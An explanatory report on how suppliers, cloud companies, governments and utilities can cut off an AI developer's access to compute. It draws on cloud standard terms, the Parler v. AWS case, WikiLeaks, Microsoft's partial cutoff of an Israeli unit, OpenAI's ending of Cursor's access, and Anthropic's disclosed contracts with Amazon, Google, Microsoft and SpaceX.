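# Who can switch off an AI developer's access to compute

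## What does an AI developer need to train and run models, and who supplies it?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the largest. The models behind chatbots and coding agents consist of billions of numbers, called weights. Finding good values for the weights and then using them to answer questions takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Many thousands of specialised chips do this arithmetic in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small city. The chips, data centres and power are together called compute.

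Most AI developers get at least part of their compute from other companies, and all of them can operate only as long as governments allow it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its October 2026 stock market prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", for which it competes with some of the richest technology companies in the world (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A cutoff is any act that ends or blocks a developer's use of compute or its ability to offer a model to users. Who can carry one out depends on what the developer needs and who provides it.

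### From a training run to a user's request

Training is the computation that produces a model or improves it. Engineers load a large body of text, code and other data onto storage in a data centre, and thousands of chips work through it in parallel, gradually adjusting the model's weights until it predicts the data well. The chips exchange results constantly, so they need very fast network links. A big run can last months. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run so that a fault loses them only hours of work.

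AI developers need compute for experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. Other laboratories show the same pattern.

Once the model is ready, the developer copies its weights to machines that answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference. A user's question travels over the public internet to a data centre, where software checks the account and picks a free machine, and the chips there compute the answer a word or so at a time. Serving needs less coordination between chips than a large training run does, but it has to run continuously, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI, which has around a billion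 users, divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025.

Training and running models both require software, which ties a developer to its hardware because code tuned for one company's chips does not simply run on another's. Anthropic uses four families of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software that spreads its work among them took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus passages that Forlini quotes.

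The last requirement is legal permission. Chips may need an export licence, a data centre needs building and environmental permits, and a government may restrict which customers a developer can offer a model to.

### The suppliers at each layer

Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei account for the large majority of global AI compute. Nvidia sells its chips to many buyers, while Google and Amazon originally designed theirs for their own data centres and rent much of that capacity to others.

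Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rely on contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make the chips they design, and above all on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the foundry business at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). IDC (2026), another research firm, uses a broader definition of the industry and expects TSMC's share to be 44% for the year. Both figures include chips for phones, cars and other products, so neither measures TSMC's share of AI chips specifically. IDC describes TSMC as dominant in the most advanced processes, with its 3-nanometre lines full, and lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (Google's partner on its chips) among the customers driving demand. TrendForce's *Global Foundry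 Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the industry's growth partly to a continuing shortage of advanced capacity for AI processors.

Foundries do not sell to AI developers. If a foundry stopped production, developers would face a shortage of new chips months later, but chips already in data centres would keep working. The parties that can stop machines already in use are further down the supply chain.

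The developer's most direct supplier is the cloud company, which buys chips, installs them and rents them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest general cloud companies, are known as hyperscalers. They took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That total includes a great deal of ordinary business computing, so ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who holds AI compute. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A separate Epoch AI breakdown shows that Google held the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

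Newer companies, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. The most successful is CoreWeave, which grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and is now one of the ten largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

The company that owns the chips does not always own the building that houses them. Epoch AI traced the financing of one Anthropic project in which the chips are Google's and sit in five data centres from Fluidstack, a neocloud. Separate groups of lenders paid for the chips and the buildings. Broadcom has promised conditional support for much of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google has promised conditional support for the building debt if Fluidstack stops paying. A single block of capacity can involve half a dozen companies, not counting the electricity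 supplier.

For sites, the share of a developer's own compute in one place matters more to it than world market shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana at the equivalent of 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The H100 is an older model used as a common yardstick, and the conversion is rough because it compares peak arithmetic speeds on paper. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user, and it estimates Anthropic's total at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. If both figures are about right, up to two fifths of the company's compute was on one campus. The compute of xAI, now part of SpaceX, was even more concentrated. Its two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held around 550,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), out of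 a total somewhat above 600,000.

Power is also supplied locally. Even in a country with many power companies, a data centre usually depends on one local utility and one grid operator, unless its owner has built generators. The AI chips sold worldwide by the start of 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. With its other equipment, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.

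### Developers that own their compute and developers that rent it

The estimates below, from Epoch AI, cover the five developers with the most compute. The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, because neither company discloses how much of its compute goes to its leading AI laboratory.

| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
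| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Uses its parent's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google; added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Uses its parent's chips, plus some rented capacity |
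| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly uses its own data centres |

A developer that uses a lot of compute does not necessarily control it. OpenAI probably had the most compute of the five, but cloud partners own virtually all of it, as they do Anthropic's. Smaller laboratories mostly rent too. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

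Companies that own their compute are exposed in other ways. DeepMind runs on Google's own machines but shares them with the company's other businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, whose paying customers include Anthropic. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute and still signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. Outside investors or data centre builders may also own part of a site, as they do with some of xAI's, and lenders have a claim on chips used as collateral for loans.

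Developers that rent computing power often rent it from their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that large technology companies have both the means and the motive to use their control of computing infrastructure against smaller developers, and can in effect choose which ones succeed. The ownership figures show that they have the means, but the motive is less clear, at least when it comes to the biggest renters, because a cloud company that denied Anthropic chips would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment. A small laboratory without such an investor has less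 protection.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on suppliers through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings, but it still leases the computing capacity from them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with about $321 billion of signed leases that had yet to begin (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

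### Why losing serving capacity hurts sooner

A developer that loses its training machines will release its next model late. If its staff have kept a recent checkpoint somewhere they can reach, they can resume the run on other machines. Meanwhile, customers keep using the existing models and may not notice anything for months.

When a developer loses the machines that serve its model, requests fail at once, as do products that other companies have built on the model, and revenue stops. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $184 million a day. Many of its costs would continue, since by November it had some $900 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). An outage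 would also give customers a reason to leave, which they can do at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

A developer that loses only some of its serving machines can move research machines over to answer users, because many chips can do either job, but this sets back work on its next model. Buying replacements in a hurry is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in that same quarter on compute under short-term commitments. It said this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals, and named this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss.

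Developers cannot move some of the capacity that serves their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's Claude models through their own platforms, on machines Anthropic may not control. Epoch AI estimates that this channel brought in 20–25% of the revenue from serving Anthropic's models in 2025 while using about a tenth of its compute. A cloud company that dropped Anthropic could therefore cut off a sales channel as well as computing capacity.

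### Five forms of cutoff, and four questions to ask of each

Suspension is, on paper, the mildest form of cutoff. The provider temporarily stops service, typically because it believes the customer has broken its rules. The contract survives and the customer may get its account back, but suspension can also be the fastest form of cutoff. For instance, Amazon's cloud division suspended the social network Parler in January 2021.

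A supplier can also end a contract or decline to renew it, sometimes without giving a reason. Anthropic rents machines from SpaceX under agreements that either party may end on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

A supplier's failure to deliver promised capacity is harder to see than a cutoff of existing access, because the developer never had the capacity. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. The gap between the two can be large. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, identifies $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. A developer that has planned its next model around such capacity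 may have no quick substitute if it doesn't arrive.

A government can make some uses of the machines illegal without disabling them. It can forbid a supplier from selling to a developer, or forbid the developer from offering its model to certain people. In June 2026, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against a US export control (Fortune, 2026).

The fifth form is loss of power or site, which happens when a utility disconnects a data centre or when a court, local authority or storm closes it. Everyone with machines in the building loses the use of them at the same time, regardless of their contracts.

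Real cases can mix these forms. A government order may reach the developer as a suspension notice from its cloud company, and a late grid connection will look like a supplier's failure to deliver. So the first thing to establish is who decides, since appealing to the cloud company achieves little if the US government made the decision. The second is how much notice the developer gets, because copying weights to another provider and redirecting users takes time. The third is how much compute the developer loses, which differs greatly between the closure of one campus, the departure of one cloud company and a legal order that binds every supplier. Each of these could affect training, serving or both.

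A developer that loses access to compute might appeal to the supplier, ask a court to restore service, claim damages or find another provider. Damages may cover lost revenue if the contract allows it, but they arrive long after users have gone elsewhere.

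## When can a cloud provider suspend or end service under its standard terms?

Cloud providers publish standard terms that apply to any customer who has not negotiated a different contract. A customer accepts the terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS) by ticking a box or starting to use the service. The largest AI developers sign negotiated contracts, but a start-up or university laboratory that rents a few hundred chips may have only the standard terms. In January 2021, a US federal judge considered whether AWS's terms allowed it to take the social network Parler offline.

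### What the published terms allow

The AWS (2026) customer agreement allows the company to suspend a customer "immediately upon notice", so the customer may get no advance warning. AWS needs only to "reasonably determine" that one of its grounds applies, such as material breach of the agreement, unpaid bills or insolvency. The broadest grounds allow AWS to suspend a customer whose use of the service poses a security risk to anyone, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could expose AWS or a third party to legal liability.

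The same grounds apply to what the customer's own users do. If someone used a start-up's coding agent to break into another company's network, AWS could treat that as a security risk to a third party and suspend the start-up. The start-up would still owe any fees that AWS billed during the suspension.

AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or for a material breach that the customer has not fixed within 30 days. It can end the agreement immediately if the problem that justified a suspension cannot be fixed, if it loses the right to a partner's technology, or "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". The last ground covers government requests that are not backed by a court order.

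The reason for ending the agreement also affects the customer's data. When AWS ends an agreement without cause, it leaves the customer's files in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve them if it has paid its bills. AWS makes no such promise when it ends the agreement for breach or on grounds that allow immediate termination. A developer that stored its only copy of a model's weights with AWS could then lose the model as well as its access to compute.

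The table compares these terms with the standard terms of the other two hyperscalers. The Microsoft column covers its Customer Agreement and acceptable use policy from 2025. The Google column covers its 2025 terms and a change from September 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the changed clauses include one on immediate termination for breaches that cannot be cured.

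| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | At once on notice, for risk, material breach, non-payment or insolvency | During any material breach, with advance notice where reasonable | After 24 hours if the customer has not corrected a breach of the acceptable use policy; at once on four other grounds |
| Ending without a reason | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice; existing subscriptions run to the end of their term | 30 days' notice |
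| Ending for breach | After 30 days without a remedy; at once if no remedy is possible | After 30 days without a remedy | After 30 days without a remedy; at once if no remedy is possible |
| Acceptable use policy forbids, among other things | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, inciting violence, attacking networks | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, malware, uses where a failure could kill or injure | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, malware, attacking networks |
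| Cap on damages | Fees for the affected services over the previous 12 months | Fees for the affected product over the previous 12 months | Fees over the previous 12 months |

Google gives customers the clearest chance to fix a breach of its acceptable use policy, but 24 hours is very little time if the fix means retraining a model or reviewing thousands of accounts. Google can also suspend service immediately, with no hearing beforehand, as ConductAtlas points out. The four grounds for doing so are harm to the service or its other users, suspected break-ins, legal requirements and breaches of certain usage restrictions. The September changes also let Google suspend a customer who pays by a delayed method, such as bank transfer, if it reasonably decides that the customer may not pay.

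Because damages are capped, a provider risks little money by suspending a customer too hastily. Suppose a start-up pays AWS $2 million a year and a wrongful suspension costs it $10 million in sales. The cap would limit its claim to about $2 million, and AWS's agreement separately excludes liability for lost revenue, lost customers or unavailable service, so the start-up might recover almost nothing.

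A provider can also change its terms. AWS's changes take effect when it posts them. Material changes to Google's cloud terms take effect 30 days after posting, or immediately if the law requires them, according to the version that Google (2026) supplied to the UK government's online marketplace. A customer who objects can stop using the service.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network founded in 2018, presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It accepted AWS's standard agreement in June 2018, and by January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts.

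AWS described its warnings to Parler in its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). On 17 November 2020, after receiving reports of violent threats on Parler, it sent the company two examples and asked whether they broke Parler's own rules. Parler replied two days later that it had passed one of them to its regular contact for investigation. Over the next seven weeks AWS reported more than 100 further posts, including calls to assassinate politicians and shoot police officers. But Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told the court that AWS had seemed keen to expand the relationship during this period.

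On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. On 8 and 9 January AWS spoke to Parler's executives about how the company moderated posts. The executives proposed further steps that relied almost entirely on volunteers, and Matze, Parler's chief executive, disclosed a backlog of 26,000 reports of posts that broke its rules. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and promised to preserve Parler's data and help the company move elsewhere. AWS suspended its services on the night of 10 January, and Parler went offline.

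Parler sued the next morning, claiming that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain trade, broken its contract and unlawfully interfered with Parler's business. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would put the site back online while the case went ahead. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that both fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January, ten days after Parler filed, in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

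The judge found almost no evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter. Parler had argued that AWS punished it for posts that AWS tolerated on Twitter, but AWS did not host Twitter's feed. AWS and Twitter had signed a hosting deal in December 2020 but had not yet put it into effect. An AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler, and Parler offered no evidence that they had.

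Parler's contract claim depended on two neighbouring clauses. The first let either side end the agreement if the other committed a material breach and did not cure it within 30 days. Parler argued that it was entitled to the 30 days and had learned of the alleged breach only hours before the shutdown. The second clause let AWS end the agreement immediately, with no chance to cure, whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had whenever it determined that the customer was in breach. Read together, the clauses let AWS choose whether to allow 30 days for a cure.

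AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, not terminated the contract. In its reply, Parler (2021) accused AWS of using the word "suspension" to avoid the 30-day notice rule. The judge thought the distinction made no difference at this stage, since AWS could do either on the same grounds. Parler disputed how much warning it had received and how AWS had treated it, but its case suffered most because it never denied that the posts violated the acceptable use policy. The interference claim failed for much the same reason, because a company that uses its contractual rights in good faith does not interfere improperly.

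Judge Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable, and noted that the threat of going out of business can count as irreparable harm. But Parler had conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for a court order. A court may leave a customer offline because damages can compensate it later, even though standard terms limit those damages to a year's fees. The judge also refused to make AWS host violent posts while Parler worked on a better moderation system.

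### How long Parler stayed offline, and how the case ended

On the evening before the shutdown, Matze predicted less than 12 hours of downtime and posted that Parler had prepared by avoiding Amazon's proprietary systems. Parler put up a single static page on 17 January. It restored the network for existing users on 15 February, five weeks after it went dark, but without the posts from before the shutdown.

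By late January, Matze's explanation for the delay contradicted his earlier confidence. Parler had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, and Amazon's decision had deterred other suppliers. Twilio, which sent Parler's login codes by text message, had dropped it, as had Okta, which managed its staff accounts, and the database company ScyllaDB. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, said it would not take Parler as a customer. Parler eventually moved to SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles.

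Parler withdrew the federal lawsuit on 2 March 2021 and filed a new one in a Washington state court the same day, as MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021) reported. The new suit accused Amazon of breach of contract and defamation and asked for a jury trial. Amazon had the case moved to federal court within a day, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services* (2021). In September, eight months after the shutdown, Judge Rothstein sent it back to the state court, and the companies had still not got past the question of which court should hear the case.

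Parler's federal case ended without a final ruling on whether AWS had broken the contract. The outcome of the state case is unclear. Parler's former owner, Parlement Technologies, later went bankrupt, and in August 2025 a judge confirmed its plan to liquidate, according to Law360's *Parlement Technologies, Inc*.

AWS has since narrowed the clause that decided Parler's contract claim. It can no longer end an agreement immediately just because it has the right to suspend. Unless the problem can't be fixed, it must first suspend service and give the customer 30 days to fix it. A breach must also now be "material" to justify suspension, whereas the old wording covered any breach. Neither change would have kept Parler online, because suspension still takes effect immediately.

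### WikiLeaks, an Israeli intelligence unit and Cursor

Amazon had acted even faster in 2010. In late November, WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of confidential US diplomatic cables and moved its site onto Amazon's servers after attackers flooded its own servers with traffic. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about it. Amazon removed the site on 1 December.

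Amazon denied that the government's inquiry had prompted its decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken two of its terms, since WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and publishing them could injure people. WikiLeaks did not sue, so no judge tested that explanation. The site was soon running on European servers. Because the terms gave Amazon separate grounds to end service, outsiders cannot tell how much the senator's call mattered.

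Microsoft moved more slowly and cut off much less. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken those terms. After the report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a new review, and employees protested at its headquarters during it.

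In late September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity. Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled out reading the customer's files, so it relied on its own business records. These supported parts of the press reports, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of that data centre within days of the first story, well before Microsoft acted.

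OpenAI's decision about Cursor concerned access to models rather than computers. Cursor makes a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

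OpenAI's negotiated contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the customer. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove that SpaceX would repeat its earlier conduct. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and no access to its next model, Astra.

The threat to Cursor was smaller than the announcement suggested, and Cursor had fallback options that Parler lacked. OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, according to a figure from co-founder Michael Truell reported by Hart (2026) in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*. Cursor and SpaceX had also released their own model, Grok 4.5, in July. Truell said that talks with OpenAI were under way, and Anthropic announced that it would add computing power to support its Claude models in Cursor, as Kitson (2026) noted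 in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*.

### How far these cases apply to a large AI developer

A small developer on standard terms is in much the same legal position as Parler. Its best hope would be to dispute the breach, which Parler never did. AWS has to act reasonably, so the developer would have an argument if it could show that AWS had misread the facts, but it would have to make that argument while its service was down. Arguing that it had too many users to police would not help much. Parler blamed its backlog on a sudden surge of new users, and Judge Rothstein still found that it was unlikely to win.

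A large developer has more protection because negotiated contracts can override the standard terms and because the provider would lose more revenue by dropping it. ConductAtlas advises Google's business customers to check whether their contracts provide longer notice or more time to fix a breach. Losing Parler cost AWS little, but Amazon would lose far more revenue by dropping Anthropic, in which it also owns a stake. A provider with that much to lose will usually try to settle a dispute privately first.

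That makes the WikiLeaks case a poor guide to what Amazon would do to Anthropic. A call from a senator's office is unlikely to outweigh so much revenue, and a government that wanted to cut Anthropic off would probably need a formal legal power. The case remains relevant to a small laboratory that has upset a politician. AWS's standard agreement now allows it to end service in response to government requests.

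Microsoft's decision is closer to what a large developer might face, because Microsoft acted even though the customer was a government ministry with a valuable account. It could withdraw particular services without ending the relationship, so it had much less to lose. A cloud company in a dispute with a large AI developer could do something similar, for instance by refusing one type of chip or one data centre for a particular use. Like Microsoft, it would be able to see how much storage and computing the customer used, but it might learn what they were used for only from journalists or the customer's own staff.

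The Cursor case applies most directly to the large developers because it concerned a negotiated contract between companies that also compete. OpenAI ended the arrangement despite the revenue, but it stood to lose far less than Amazon would by dropping Anthropic, because so little of Cursor's traffic was at stake. The clause OpenAI used depended on who owned the customer, so good conduct could not have protected Cursor. An AI developer with a similar clause in its compute contract could lose its machines if a rival of its supplier bought the developer.

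The law would not necessarily protect a customer whose provider ends service. European rules on switching between cloud providers protect only customers who want to leave, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

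## What do the contracts between AI developers and their compute suppliers allow?

Large AI developers negotiate their compute contracts, and outsiders rarely see the signed documents. Outsiders can read summaries when a company sells shares to the public in the United States, because it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SpaceX filed one on 20 May 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November. Suppliers also file reports, so two companies may describe the same contract differently.

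### Minimum payments, fixed terms and exits

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 commits it to pay at least $110 billion to Amazon, $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a supplier that failed to deliver would lose the income.

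These minimums are risky for Anthropic because its own customers have made few such promises. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to Kahn, and it has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Anthropic would still owe the minimums if demand fell or if it paused its work for safety reasons. Missed payments are one of the most common grounds for a cloud company to suspend a developer's service.

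TeraWulf, a data centre company, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery from late 2027, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which draws on TeraWulf's filings. But a long contract protects the developer only if the supplier can't end it early. A right of termination for convenience lets one or both sides leave without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. A three-year contract with such a clause may guarantee only a few months of supply.

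Some contracts also depend on events that have not happened yet. Nscale, a neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for Anthropic's capacity. If Lambda, another neocloud, fails to secure a lease on a building, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment lapses. The deal with the chip maker AMD depends on terms that include price and financing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion that is conditional or can be terminated falls due by the end of September 2027. If a lender pulls out of one of these projects, Anthropic may learn about it long before the machines were due, but it would still have to find other machines.

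### The SpaceX contract from May to October 2026

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It did not disclose the deal's price, length or exit terms. xAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus II, so the older one was free to rent out. Anthropic immediately used the extra machines to raise its customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

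Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared how the two companies have described the deal to investors, and the terms it quotes contain no such condition. SpaceX has not filed the agreements, so a clause about harm could still exist. Such a clause would add little once SpaceX can give notice, because it could then end the deal without giving a reason. The clause would matter if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days, or during the months when neither side may give notice. Anthropic would then need to know who decides whether its AI has harmed humanity, and on what evidence.

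SpaceX's S-1 disclosed the first terms two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

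Musk objected to that reading about a week later. He wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, and that the deal was a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the machines back. Musk also publicly promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but the filed descriptions do not list this as a contract term.

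The final prospectus, dated 12 June, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Those three months plus the 90-day notice period come to about 180 days, so the deal could have ended in early November 2026. Musk's figure of 180 days may have been this total. Taken literally, his wording would have guaranteed Anthropic about nine months. Either way, the firm commitment was a small part of the $45 billion.

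The short term also helped SpaceX with the SEC. On 29 May the regulator's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. Companies must file a contract made in the ordinary course of business if they are "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it was not dependent on the agreements in this way. It argued that if they ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced AI chips were scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

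The two companies then enlarged the deal. By late September Anthropic's draft filing gave a maximum of $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The public S-1 in October gave a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December. Either company can still end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

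The maximum therefore overstates what Anthropic has to pay. If SpaceX delivers on schedule, the monthly fees from December until the earliest possible exits total between $12 billion and $19 billion. The lower figure is four months at $3.1 billion, as if both agreements ended at the start of April, and the higher is six months, as if both ran to the end of May. The actual amount depends on how the fee is divided between the two agreements, which neither company has disclosed.

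### If SpaceX gave notice on the first permitted day

The S-1 summary gives the months in which the initial periods end, January and March 2027, but not the days. If SpaceX gave notice on the day each period ended, Anthropic would lose part of the SpaceX capacity between 1 April and 1 May and the rest between 30 May and 29 June.

Anthropic would have at least 90 days to prepare, three times the notice in AWS's standard terms. It would also know from the first loss that a second could follow.

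Anthropic has not published how much compute its suppliers have delivered in total, so the share of its capacity at stake can only be roughly estimated from spending. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $5.0 billion (51%) went on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX reported that a single unnamed customer had paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

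Half of the spending probably buys well under half of the capacity, because Anthropic pays more for short-term compute. Counting chips gives a lower figure. SpaceX's June prospectus covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each SpaceX chip counted as one H100 and Anthropic had added nothing else, SpaceX's share would be 325,000 ÷ (1,190,000 + 325,000), or 21%. The share could be higher because Colossus II has many newer and faster chips and the October terms more than doubled the monthly fee. But Anthropic has also added machines from other suppliers in 2026, which lowers it.

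A fifth to a half is a fair guess for late 2026. SpaceX's share of the spending will grow when it delivers the rest, since $3.1 billion a month is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the third quarter.

### Could SpaceX use the exit to raise the price?

A supplier that can end a contract without giving a reason can also threaten to end it to get better terms. Suppose SpaceX told Anthropic in January that it would give notice unless the monthly fee went up. Anthropic would have to choose between paying more and losing the machines in spring, when it would have few replacements. AMD expects to supply a first gigawatt of capacity in the first half of 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. TeraWulf's Kentucky campus comes later, and Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its conditional capacity after September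 2027.

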